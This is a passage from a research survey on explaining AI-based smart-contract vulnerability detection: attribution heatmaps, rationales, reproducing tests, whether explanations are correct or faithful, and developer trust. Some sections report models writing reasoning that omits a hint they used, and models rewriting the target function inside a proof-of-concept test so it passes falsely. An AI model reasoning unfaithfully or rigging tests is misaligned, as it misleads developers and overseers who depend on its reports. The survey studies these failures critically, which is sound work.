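| Late balance update alone | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The external call adds 0.3 if it comes first (from 0.1 to 0.4) and 0.7 if it comes second (from 0.2 to 0.9), so its contribution is the average, 0.5. The late update adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, for an average of 0.3. The two contributions add up to the full rise of 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.9.

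These numbers measure influence on the score, not whether the code is unsafe. The calculation uses only four outputs of the model and never runs the contract. If the model gave the same scores to a harmless function, the contributions would still be 0.5 and 0.3.

They also hide how the features work together. A second model with scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9 would have exactly the same contributions, and so an identical heatmap. But the first model's score depends mostly on the combination, which is what makes the function reentrant, while the second model only adds up two warning signs and would give 0.6 to a function that makes an external call in the safe order.

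Removing a feature from real code is awkward too. The late update depends on the order of the lines, so removing it means moving line 5 above line 3. Software that deletes line 5 instead creates a worse bug, because the balance never falls and a customer can withdraw repeatedly without reentrancy. A good model's score might then stay high, which would make line 5 seem unimportant.

Twenty features have over a million combinations, so software usually tests a sample. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), which studies models that make decisions about text, found that 512 combinations gave results close to those from 1,024. It also found that replacing words with a placeholder distorted the results, because such inputs were unusual for the models. For this reason, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful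 only if it predicts the effect of removing parts of the input and the model was trained to handle inputs with those parts missing.

*XAST* (Veeraiah, 2026) applies these methods to contracts. It turns Solidity code into a syntax tree, which records how the parts of the program fit together, and gives the tree to a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Shapley values then estimate how much each feature contributed to the verdict, and a heatmap marks the lines behind it. Veeraiah reports 4% better precision than other neural networks, which measures detection, not whether the heatmap is faithful to the model's reasoning.

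### The dispute over attention

Researchers once treated attention as a built-in explanation of a model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg recount that Jain and Wallace challenged this in 2019 by looking for different attention maps that led to similar decisions. If a model would give much the same answer with quite different attention weights, it is doubtful that the original weights are the reason for that answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised this test and instead trained whole models to imitate the original's decisions while producing different maps. They also found that some maps carry useful information about a model.

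Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to label an explanation method simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task.

*ORACAL* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) compares attention with two other explanation methods on smart contracts. Its detector represents a contract as a graph of code blocks, variables and functions, and adds notes from a language model. Each method picks the ten most important points in the graph. The paper then compares the corresponding lines of code with the lines that people had marked as part of the flaw, measuring overlap as the number of lines in both sets divided by the number in either.

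| Method | How it finds important code | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Reads the detector's own weights | 19% |
| GNNExplainer | Searches for the most influential part of the graph, separately for each prediction | 28% |
| PGExplainer | Uses a second network trained to pick out influential parts | 33% |

Even with PGExplainer, about 59% of the highlighted lines were not among those that people had marked. In one contract with unchecked payments, attention highlighted the line that declares the compiler version. This doesn't help a developer, and Tran and colleagues treat it as a failure of attention. But the detector may have relied on that line, for instance because old compiler versions were more common among flawed contracts in its training data. The highlight would then be faithful and the detector at fault, and measuring overlap with human markings can't show whether that is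 the case.

A more direct test is to remove the highlighted code and measure how the score changes. Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when the highlighted code is removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only that code remains. If the heatmap for the first model above marked only the external call, comprehensiveness would be 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and sufficiency 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A claim that a heatmap is faithful therefore means little unless it names the test. One reason the measures disagree is that a cue can be enough to produce the score on its own and still be unnecessary, if other cues would also produce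 it.

### Locations and written rationales

A location is simpler than a heatmap because it only shows the developer where the suspected fault is. *Reentrancy Vulnerability Detection and Localization* (2023) describes a system that first decides whether a contract is reentrant and then looks for the statements responsible. For `withdraw()`, the system should return both line 3 and line 5.

*A Study of Synthetic-Data-Enhanced Analysis for Smart Contracts* (Nguyen, 2025), a different thesis from *BreachT5*, gives both the location of a flaw and a written rationale. The detector is a graph network that passes information within and between functions, then labels each function separately. On real contracts, its best version had a precision of 95% and a recall of 52%. Even if it caught the flaw in `withdraw()`, it would identify only the function, so the developer would still have to find the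 two lines.

A language model writes the rationale, which has five fields: the bug's name, the affected area, a description, the impact and a remedy. Nguyen created training examples by giving GPT-4o flawed code with the correct label and having it fill in the fields, then tuned CodeLlama-13B on them, much as Yu and colleagues tuned their models on explanations. Germano and Duarte, in *A Study on Vulnerability Explanation Using Large Language Models*, use a similar template for Java. It covers why the flaw exists, what damage it could do, how someone could exploit it and how to fix it.

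In Nguyen's system, the model that writes the rationale never sees the graph network's calculations, so its text can explain the code correctly but not why the graph network flagged the function. A model that justifies its own verdict may not give its reasons much more faithfully. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language-model training favours convincing explanations over faithful ones. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites a study in which attribution methods were more faithful than explanations that models wrote on request.

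One of Nguyen's examples shows how a rationale can mislead a developer about the code. A function sends one ether without checking whether the payment succeeded, then transfers tokens. The tuned CodeLlama identified the missing check but suggested no fix. GPT-4o wrote a fluent explanation of reentrancy and recommended moving the contract's updates before the payment, but that wouldn't add the missing check.

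Nguyen rejects GPT-4o's diagnosis because the function changes nothing before the payment. This reasoning is wrong because reentrancy depends on what the function does after the payment. GPT-4o may therefore have detected a second problem, but its explanation still didn't match the labelled flaw.

### Structured records

A structured record breaks the rationale into separate claims. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, developed a format for memory errors in C and C++. Its four linked parts cover the relevant variables, the changes along each path through the code, the rule under test and the verdict. A version for `withdraw()` might look like this:

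| Part | Claims |
|---|---|
| Scope | The function uses `balances[msg.sender]` and pays `msg.sender` |
| Changes | Line 2 reads the balance, line 3 pays and runs the recipient's code, line 5 sets the balance to zero |
| Rule | Outside code must not run while the old balance is still recorded, but line 3 allows it |
| Verdict | Vulnerable to reentrancy |

A developer can check each claim against a particular line. In the main example from Hu and colleagues, a model correctly reported that a program used memory after releasing it, but blamed the wrong function because of an outdated comment. That mistake is easy to miss in a paragraph of prose, but the record lists "this function releases the memory" as a separate entry, which a developer can see is false by reading the function's code.

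A record can also state what information the model lacked. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a language model describe C and C++ functions from seven angles, such as data flow and arithmetic, without giving a verdict. A field for missing context lists facts that can't be determined from the visible code. For `withdraw()`, the entry might be that other functions could use the same balances. The descriptions mainly serve as input to a separate classifier, so they don't explain its verdict either. They raised the classifier's F1 by 7.3 percentage points.

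### Fixes and tests

If a model suggests the standard repair for `withdraw()`, a developer can compile the new version, run the project's existing tests and confirm that a second withdrawal pays nothing. These checks don't show that the original was vulnerable, because the same change would be harmless in a function that was already safe. A suggested fix is also unreliable if the diagnosis behind it is wrong, as GPT-4o's advice about the unchecked payment shows.

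A test that reproduces the fault gives much stronger evidence. *PoCo* (2025) calls it good practice for an audit report to include a runnable demonstration along with the fault's description and impact, and presents an agent that writes the demonstration from an auditor's notes. For `withdraw()`, the test would run on a private copy with no real money. Two test customers deposit one ether each, one tries to withdraw twice in the same transaction, and the test checks whether that customer ends up with more than one ether.

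A test can pass without showing a flaw in the original contract. *SmartPoC* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that models sometimes rewrite the target function inside the test, which then demonstrates a flaw in the model's own code. Its system removes such rewrites before running the test. It also compares the contract's records before and after, because running to the end doesn't by itself show that a test caused harm. On two benchmarks, at least 98% of the findings the system confirmed were real. On recent contracts, a manual check found that 75% were real, so a person still needs to review confirmed findings.

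*Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026) restricts the model further. A developer writes a test for a property the contract should have, leaving blanks for details such as amounts, transactions and helper contracts. GPT-5 fills in the blanks, and the software runs the completed test against the real contract. In this prototype, a person checks that the model has filled in only what it was allowed to.

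The tool returned 48 counterexamples, none of them false, and missed four others that the researchers could construct by hand. All the tests used variants of one small bank contract. When the tool finds no counterexample, it returns "true?", with a question mark because a failed search does not prove that none exists.

The bank's `withdraw` function updates the balance before paying, but it still violates the property that a withdrawal leaves other customers' balances unchanged, because the recipient's code can make a deposit for someone else while the withdrawal is running. The counterexample is genuine, but nobody loses money, so even after a test proves that a property fails, someone has to decide whether the property matters.

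### The same finding in six forms

The forms differ most when a finding is wrong. Suppose a model also reports repeated withdrawals in the variant of `withdraw()` that subtracts the amount after paying. This is a false alarm because Solidity 0.8 would cancel the whole transaction. The last column shows whether each form would help a developer notice the error.

| Form | What the developer can verify for the original `withdraw()` | Helps with the variant? |
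|---|---|---|
| Highlighted code | Which code influenced the score, if they can rerun the model | No |
| Location | That the payment in line 3 comes before the update in line 5 | No, the order is the same |
| Written rationale | Each statement, after picking it out of the prose | Only if the reader thinks of the compiler version |
| Structured record | Each claim against its line | Yes, if it has to state how the second withdrawal ends |
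| Suggested fix | That the new version blocks a second payment | No, the change works there too |
| Reproducing test | That the second payment goes through | Yes, the customer can't keep the extra money |

The test is the only form of explanation that checks the compiler's behaviour without relying on anyone to remember it. But if the test fails on the variant, that rules out only the sequence of calls it made, and an attack through another function could still work.

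## Are the explanations correct when the label is correct?

Suppose a model correctly labels `withdraw()` vulnerable but wrongly explains that line 5 clears the balance even when the payment fails. The model gets full credit on a test that scores only labels, but a developer who trusts the explanation will try to fix a problem that doesn't exist and leave the reentrancy vulnerability in place.

*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao et al., 2026) gives a real example in C, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function that could read past the end of a block of memory. But it attributed the flaw to a different line and described the flawed line as "good practice". iAudit, the smart-contract tool with separate models for verdicts and explanations, had a similar weakness. Only 38% of its explanations matched the causes that auditors had given.

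### How researchers score an explanation

The most direct way to check explanations is to have experts read each one alongside the code, but this takes a lot of time. When Yu and colleagues tested Smart-LLaMA-DPO, five security experts rated 4,244 explanations from four systems in 40 hours, or about 34 seconds per explanation. Each expert covered a different type of flaw, so only one expert rated each explanation.

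Researchers can also write down the true cause of each flaw and compare every explanation with it. Text-similarity software is too crude for this comparison. Germano and Duarte used such software to compare six models' explanations of 170 Java flaws with GPT-4o's, and the main score differed by at most 2% between models. When they read explanations themselves, they found that every model, including GPT-4o, struggled with complex flaws, even though the prompt included the type of flaw.

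A language model can do the judging instead. Yu and colleagues chose Llama-3.1-70B because it agreed with experts on 90% of 40 trial explanations. On the full set, as in the Smart-LLaMA study, it gave top marks for correctness more often than the experts did:

| System that wrote the explanations | Top marks from the model judge | Top marks from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 55% | 34% |
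| FTSmartAudit | 53% | 33% |
| iAudit | 67% | 37% |
| Smart-LLaMA-DPO | 79% | 61% |

Much of the gap arises because the experts often gave the second-highest mark instead of the highest. The judge gave one of the top two marks only two to six percentage points more often than the experts did.

Putra and colleagues, who also used a model judge, report that its scores hardly changed when they repeated the test. The scores could still be wrong, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

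A program can check some claims in an explanation against the code, such as whether a variable exists or whether one line comes before another. It can do this reliably only if the model writes the explanation in a fixed format.

### Wrong causes behind correct verdicts

Lu and colleagues tested ten models on 114 known flaws in open-source software, none of it written in Solidity. Each model saw both the flawed code and the repaired version, once with a basic prompt and once with a prompt that named the class of flaw to look for, for a total of 4,560 answers. They then used GPT-5 to compare the cause given in each answer with a reference cause that people had verified.

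In 725 (30.3%) of their 2,394 correct verdicts, the models gave the wrong cause. The share was 35% with the basic prompt and 26% when the prompt named the class. Two of the researchers checked 400 of GPT-5's decisions by hand. GPT-5 was wrong in 9% of the mismatches it had found and 1.5% of the matches. Correcting for these errors would lower the 30.3% to about 29%.

Only 52.5% of the verdicts were correct on an evenly balanced set, which is little better than guessing. The 2,394 include correct "safe" verdicts on repaired code, where there is no flaw to explain, so the share with a wrong cause may be higher among correct alarms. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the flawed code but gave the right cause for less than 10% of it. At least seven in eight of its correct alarms had the wrong explanation.

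From the 400 hand-checked answers, the team identified 12 kinds of mistake in four groups. The examples below apply them to `withdraw()`:

| Group | Kinds of mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong focus | Examining code unrelated to the flaw | Discussing only the `require` check |
| Misread code | Errors about data, execution order, or logic within or between functions | Stating that line 5 runs before line 3 |
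| Faulty argument | Ignoring contrary evidence, mistaking a surface feature for the cause, false assumptions, contradictions | Reporting reentrancy without considering a lock |
| Invention and padding | Made-up code, far-fetched attacks, repetition | Citing an owner-only check that doesn't exist |

Misread code and faulty arguments were the most common types of error for every model. Explanations often failed to account for evidence against their conclusion, such as an existing safety check, or got the logic within a single function wrong. One mistake often led to another. The paper's abstract attributes the 30.3% to "hallucinated or causally wrong reasoning", but invented code was less common than misread code.

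Lu and colleagues also rewrote 100 small test programs without changing what they did, for example by renaming variables and adding code that never runs. Their F1 score counts a flaw as found only if the stated cause is right. After the rewriting, the average score fell from 53% to 27% with the basic prompt, and from 62% to 48% with a prompt that named the class of flaw. These drops are consistent with the renaming experiment by Susan and colleagues on Solidity, although that study scored only whether the models reported the right flaw.

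### Training a model to connect its steps

Lu and colleagues' remedy, DAGVUL, trains a model to write its reasoning as a graph in which each step must name the earlier steps it depends on. For `withdraw()`, two starting facts would be that line 3 pays the caller and that line 5 clears the balance. A later step would cite both to infer that the recipient's code runs while the old balance is still recorded. The graph ends with a verdict of vulnerable or safe.

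The model first learns the format from 8,157 graphs written by DeepSeek-R1. It then attempts each problem repeatedly. It gets one reward if every line of reasoning in its graph leads to a conclusion, which a program can check, and another if the conclusion agrees with the known answer, which DeepSeek-R1 judges. Neither reward depends on whether the intermediate steps are true.

The test had 57 flawed samples and 57 repaired ones. With the basic prompt, the results for Qwen3-8B were:

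| Version of Qwen3-8B | Flaws found with the right cause | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no training | 44 of 57 | 57% | 66% |
| DAGVUL | 33 of 57 | 92% | 71% |

Training removed most of the false alarms, but also 11 correct findings. This may suit a developer with little time to review alarms, but it is a bad tradeoff for someone auditing a contract that will hold a lot of money. Two general coding agents that could look up more of the project, Claude Code and Codex, did better without special training, scoring 78% and 81% respectively.

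### Checking every claim

An explanation can name the right cause and still include false statements. Hu and colleagues, who devised the structured record for memory errors, had two security experts look for such statements in four models' free-text answers about 64 pairs of C functions. One function in each pair had a use-after-free flaw, meaning it used memory after releasing it, and the other was the repaired version.

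| Model | Correct verdicts | Flawed functions where it named the right class | Answers with unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 16% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 13% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 3% | 22% |

The models named the right class for only two to ten of the 64 flawed functions, partly because they saw only part of each project. Whether a function uses released memory can depend on what another function does, and the models often made assumptions about code they couldn't see.

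Hu and colleagues state in their abstract that about 60% of correct verdicts come with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the published breakdown doesn't support that figure. The experts judged 55% to 61% of claims about outside knowledge, such as earlier bug reports, to be false. But only Sonnet 5 made such claims often, in 44% of its answers, while the other three models made them in at most 2%. Even if all the answers containing these claims had correct verdicts, the share for those three models would be under half.

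One of the paper's examples is also doubtful. Sonnet 5 cited the bug report CVE-2019-6974, which the paper describes as a reference-counting defect and not a use-after-free. But according to the public entry, a reference-counting error in the same function leads to a use-after-free, so the citation was apt for the flawed version and wrong only for the repaired one.

Hu and colleagues built VERA to run eight automatic checks on structured records. It handles only C and C++, but comparable checks on a record for `withdraw()` could catch these mistakes:

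| Check | Mistake it would catch | Done by |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The record leaves out the payment in line 3 | Program |
| Assumptions | It takes for granted that the recipient is a person, not a contract | Language model |
| Paths | A step refers to a path that the record never defined | Program |
| Dead code | A step relies on code that can never run | Program |
| Coverage | The record lists line 5 but skips it when tracing the balance | Program |
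| State changes | The balance becomes zero at line 3 | Program |
| Aliases | Two names for the same balance have different values | Language model |
| Verdict | The record describes a second withdrawal but concludes "safe" | Mostly program |

The team tested the checks by putting known mistakes into records, for instance by deleting a step or reversing the verdict. The checks on paths, state changes and verdicts caught all of them. The scope check caught 53% to 68%, depending on the type of flaw, and the coverage check 59% to 71%. The checks for assumptions and aliases depended heavily on the language model behind them. With GPT-4.1, they caught at most 47%.

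In Hu and colleagues' table, Mistral Large read the same records as VERA and found at least 94% of the scope and coverage mistakes, well above VERA's rate, with almost no false alarms. These results are exceptions to their conclusion that VERA matches or beats a language model on every check that a program performs. The structured format may therefore be as important as the program that checks it.

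The paper also reports that a judge reading free text missed 87% of the errors VERA detected. This figure treats VERA's findings as correct, but the paper reports no expert check of those findings in real records. The judge also assessed the model's free-text answer, while VERA assessed its structured record. The paper's table on how often the two agreed implies that the judge missed errors in at most 59% to 78% of the records VERA flagged, depending on the judge. The 87% may count individual errors instead of records.

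VERA also flagged errors in nearly every case. In one comparison, VERA and a second judge both found errors in the same 91% of cases, so VERA alone flagged at least that many. A warning that appears on almost every finding can't help a developer decide which findings to trust.

Error rates were nearly the same for correct and incorrect verdicts. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that models are often right for the wrong reasons. It could also mean that many of VERA's errors are omissions, such as a variable missing from a list, that have little bearing on the verdict. Experts could help distinguish these interpretations by reviewing a sample of the flagged records.

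### A study where most explanations got full marks

Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable result in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*. They scored 986 explanations of flaws in C, C++ and Python from zero to two for correctness and again for completeness. An explanation earned full marks for correctness if it gave the right type of flaw, location and cause, and full marks for completeness if it also gave a way to exploit the flaw or suggested a repair.

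| Model | Full marks on both scales |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% |

A single practitioner did all the scoring, with the public record of each flaw as a reference. Several differences could explain why the results look so much better than those of the other two studies:

| | Lu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues' expert audit | Lira and colleagues |
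|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Flawed and repaired | Flawed and repaired | Flawed only |
| Type of flaw | 26 classes | Use-after-free | Mixed |
| What the scorer checked | The stated cause | The class and the supporting claims | Type, location, cause and completeness |
| Scorer | GPT-5, with hand checks | Two experts | One practitioner |

The choice of functions probably explains much of this result. Every sampled function was flawed, so a model that always reported a flaw was never wrong about whether one existed. The sample also seems to have been easier than the full set. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged only 76% of all the flawed functions, but 91% of its sampled explanations got full marks for correctness. A model can't correctly explain a flaw it missed, so either the sample favoured functions it had flagged or the marking was lenient.

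Differences in scoring rules explain more of the gap with Hu and colleagues than of the gap with Lu and colleagues. Lira and colleagues could give full marks to an explanation that identifies the right cause but adds one unsupported remark, while Hu and colleagues' expert audit could count it as faulty. Lu and colleagues, like Lira and colleagues, looked mainly at the cause, so something else must account for their less favorable result.

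Better models can't explain the whole difference either. Some of Lu and colleagues' ten models were old or very small, but the newer models in Hu and colleagues' audit also did badly. Lu's and Lira's teams both used the ReposVul collection of flaws, although Lu's team combined it with two others. Memorised reports could have helped the models in either study. To settle the matter, someone would have to score the same explanations by both sets of rules.

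### What researchers have found on Solidity

Most of this evidence comes from other languages, where the typical flaws involve memory. Solidity developers don't manage memory in the same way, and many costly mistakes in contracts concern payments, permissions or business rules. The percentages above may therefore not apply to Solidity.

Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu (2025) report the best results on Solidity in *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity*. They asked GPT-4 and GPT-5 whether contracts had particular properties, such as a bank always holding enough ether to cover its customers' credits. The model had to explain why the property held or give a sequence of transactions that broke it. GPT-5 was right in 92% of 667 cases and GPT-4 in 63%.

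The team then checked 304 of GPT-5's answers by hand, counting an explanation as correct if each step followed logically and each transaction in a counterexample could run. Of the 273 answers with the right verdict, 271 had no logical error, and 247 included everything needed to establish the result. For GPT-4, which the team checked only on the bank contract, 78 of 86 answers with the right verdict had no logical error.

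This is far better than the results on C, but the task was easier. The researchers gave GPT-5 a precise property to check, so it didn't have to find out what might be wrong. The bank contract, which averaged 28 lines, accounted for 121 of the 304 answers. The researchers read only 37 answers for the two most complex contracts.

Sound logic also didn't guarantee a correct verdict, as 15 of GPT-5's 31 wrong answers contained no logical error by the team's criteria. Some left out a necessary condition or misread the property. GPT-5 also made mistakes specific to Ethereum, such as overlooking how little gas `transfer`, an older payment method, passes to the recipient.

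The team also gave GPT-5 properties from the verification firm Certora's audits of two real projects, Safe and infiniFi. GPT-5 usually found a valid counterexample when a property failed, but it missed three violations and made four errors with numbers in scientific notation. In 12 other cases, its disagreement with Certora showed that the written description of a property did not match the formal version Certora had tested.

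The ratings from Yu and colleagues' experts are less encouraging. The experts gave top marks for correctness to between 33% and 61% of explanations, depending on the system. Those figures include explanations of wrong verdicts, and all four systems used small models. In one case, a lending contract relied on the current price in a trading pool, which an attacker could manipulate. iAudit flagged the contract, but its explanation was about access permissions. A developer who followed its advice could tighten the permissions and still leave the contract open to price manipulation.

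### Does the explanation reflect how the model reached its verdict?

None of these scores measures faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects how the model chose its label. A correct account of reentrancy would pass every check above even if the model had relied only on the function's name. A false explanation can also be faithful if the model misread the code.

One way to test faithfulness is to add a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint, its written reasoning has left out an important influence on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues in which models frequently did this. For a smart contract, the hint might be a comment claiming that auditors had approved the code.

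Researchers can also change the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four such tests by Lanham and colleagues, which would work as follows for `withdraw()`:

| Test | Change | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Early answer | Ask for a verdict before any reasoning | If the verdict is the same, the reasoning may be unnecessary |
| Added mistake | Make the reasoning state that line 5 runs first | If the verdict depends on the reasoning, it should change |
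| Paraphrase | Reword the reasoning | The verdict should stay the same |
| Filler | Replace the reasoning with meaningless text | If the verdict is the same, the model didn't need the reasoning |

In these tests, the contract is still in the prompt, so a model might notice the added mistake and correct it. An unchanged verdict could then mean that the model read the contract carefully.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) explains why a sensible-looking chain of steps isn't enough. Let *e₁* be the problem, *e₂* the written intermediate step and *e₃* the answer. A model that reasons step by step works out the answer from *e₂*:

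*e₃* = *f₂*(*e₂*)

A model that skips the written step works it out directly from the problem:

*e₃* = *f*(*e₁*)

For `withdraw()`, *e₁* would be the code, *e₂* the statement that payment comes before the update, and *e₃* the verdict. When *e₂* is correct, *e₁* and *e₂* lead to the same verdict, so a reader can't tell from the text which one the verdict follows. To find out, a researcher has to replace *e₂* with a step that conflicts with *e₁* and see whether the verdict changes to match it.

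The evidence doesn't show that written reasoning is generally faithful or generally unfaithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than models without built-in reasoning, but the study tested only one kind of hint on general-knowledge questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites research showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the task, and a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

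These studies did not use smart contracts. If the pattern holds for smart contracts, a model's explanation may be least faithful for familiar flaws the model could recognise at once, such as the one in `withdraw()`, and more faithful for an accounting error that takes several steps to work out.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) takes a newer approach, comparing how information develops across a model's layers with how the written reasoning develops. It finds signs of faithfulness in how information moves through the network rather than in any single layer. The method needs access to the model's internal states, so an outside auditor could use it on an open model but not on a commercial one that returns only text.

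## What makes developers and auditors act on a finding?

In surveys, practitioners say that false alarms discourage them and that explanations make them more confident. Experiments in other fields show that people sometimes find wrong explanations convincing, so this confidence can be misplaced.

### What 150 practitioners reported

For the larger of two surveys, Abdelaziz and colleagues recruited people who develop, test or audit smart contracts through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Over three weeks, 347 people completed the 25 questions. The team kept 150 and removed those who looked like bots or gave inconsistent answers, such as claiming expertise but not recognising basic flaws. About 45% of these 150 were developers and 25% were auditors, and three quarters had one to five years of experience.

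| Topic | Answers |
|---|---|
| What raises confidence in a tool | Detailed explanations 83%, the tool's reputation 82% |
| What lowers it | Outdated tools 71%, false positives 71%, missing explanations 65% |
| Main reason for ignoring warnings | False positives 33%, unclear explanations 19%, lack of time 12%; another 35% never ignore them |
| Preferred content of an explanation | Short description 82%, suggested fix 82%, exact location 78% |
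| Longest acceptable running time | Ten minutes or less 68%; nobody accepts more than 30 |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% as the share who complained of poor integration with their work, but in the results this figure belongs to outdated tools.)

Among those who ignore warnings, about half blamed false positives and more than a quarter blamed unclear explanations. Abdelaziz and colleagues conclude that people ignore warnings because they distrust the tools, not because they don't care. But one of the most common themes in the free-text answers was checking the warning by hand. Someone who checks a warning before rejecting it is being careful, so some of these "ignored" warnings may not be a problem.

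Respondents seem to want explanations that are both detailed and short. The team suggests that they need one line and a location while sorting through warnings, and more detail once they decide to repair something. For `withdraw()`, the first message could be "Reentrancy: line 3 pays before line 5 clears the balance". The developer could then expand it to see the sequence of calls and the suggested fix.

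There is some reason to doubt the respondents' expertise. Only 63% were familiar with reentrancy, the best-known flaw in the field, and fewer than 40% knew about flash-loan attacks or price-oracle manipulation, although more than half worked on decentralised finance. Two researchers largely agreed on how to sort the free-text answers. The team treats this as further evidence of expertise, but it shows only that the answers were clear enough to sort.

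The answers are also self-reported, and no respondent used a machine-learning tool. Most used Slither (77%) or Mythril (51%), so their complaints mainly concern conventional analysers. A language model can easily supply the explanations that respondents found missing, but it can also write fluent explanations for false alarms.

*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) studied a programming plug-in that explains static analysers' warnings. In a preliminary test, some explanations presented false positives as real flaws, and a few contradicted the analyser. Participants found the explanations too long, even after the researchers had shortened them. The most experienced participant thought people might not use such a tool at all unless it ranked the findings, because the main difficulty in practice is how many there are.

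### Developers and auditors have different priorities

The 2026 results combine all roles, but an earlier survey separated developers from auditors. For *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023) contacted developers at the 200 largest decentralised-finance projects, the firms that audit them and the top 100 auditors on Code4rena. Only 10% to 16% of those contacted replied, giving a small sample of 49 (27 developers and 22 auditors), but these people were much more likely to work on contracts that attackers target.

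Auditors cared more about avoiding false alarms because they have to sort through the reports, while developers cared more about missed flaws because they wanted reassurance that their code was safe. A tool with one fixed alarm threshold will therefore suit one group better than the other. Auditors also wanted tools that were quick to set up, while developers wanted tools that fitted into their normal testing and had already helped other people find important bugs.

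About 76% of auditors spent no more than a fifth of their audit time on tools. The paper reports that 52% rated the tools 4 or 5 out of 5, but in its published breakdown only 29% gave those scores. The 52% figure is probably a mistake, since it matches the combined share for scores of 3 and 4. In the same breakdown, 38% gave a score of 1 or 2, so more auditors were dissatisfied than satisfied.

The team's own tests help explain why. They ran five conventional tools on the contracts behind 127 real attacks, and the tools found the exploited flaw in only 11 cases, all of them reentrancy. Slither found all 11, but by the published counts it also reported 402 other issues. Some of those may be real weaknesses that nobody exploited. Even so, fewer than 3% of Slither's results would have pointed an auditor to the exploited flaw.

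### When a convincing explanation is wrong

In the 2026 survey, 99% of respondents said they would be more confident in a warning that came with an explanation. Respondents rated how confident they would be that a flaw was real if the tool gave a detailed explanation, and if it gave none. The questions didn't mention whether the explanation was correct, so the answers don't show whether explanations help people judge findings.

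The danger is over-reliance, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's incorrect output or inappropriately leaving a decision to it. Models often give wrong reasons for correct verdicts, so a developer can rely too much on an explanation even when the finding is real.

To find out whether explanations help people reject wrong answers, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave difficult science and mathematics problems to people who had finished secondary school. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from an AI model, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. There were five groups of 25 people:

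| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| An explanation defending the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The one-sided explanation made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against. That rate was seven points lower than with no explanation, but each group had only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference could be chance. The paper concludes that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the full reasoning led to the same share of correct judgements and didn't make people accept more wrong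 answers.

People were also poor judges of which explanations had helped them, so a developer's opinion of an explanation is a weak measure of its value. They most often rated the one-sided explanation as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model wrote it after the AI had answered. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%).

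*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with 320 people. GPT-4o predicted from a short list of facts whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount, and it was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Adding a neutrally worded explanation made people follow the predictions more often but didn't make their decisions more accurate. A follow-up analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. More persuasive wording didn't improve accuracy either, and the most persuasive version slowed people down.

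### Explanations that readers can check

Explanations sometimes help people overrule a model. In Cohen, Feng and colleagues' *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 80 people answered verbal logic questions with the help of a model that was right on six questions out of ten. When the model was wrong, people found the right answer 27.5% of the time if they saw only its answer, and 47.5% of the time if they also saw its explanation. With explanations, they also agreed more often with the model's correct answers, and their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the model's own 60%.

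The same approach didn't work for visual puzzles. People who saw written explanations corrected only 16% of the model's mistakes, the lowest rate of any form of help, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. In a separate test with 27 people, seeing the model's answer improved accuracy, but adding an explanation raised their confidence without improving accuracy further.

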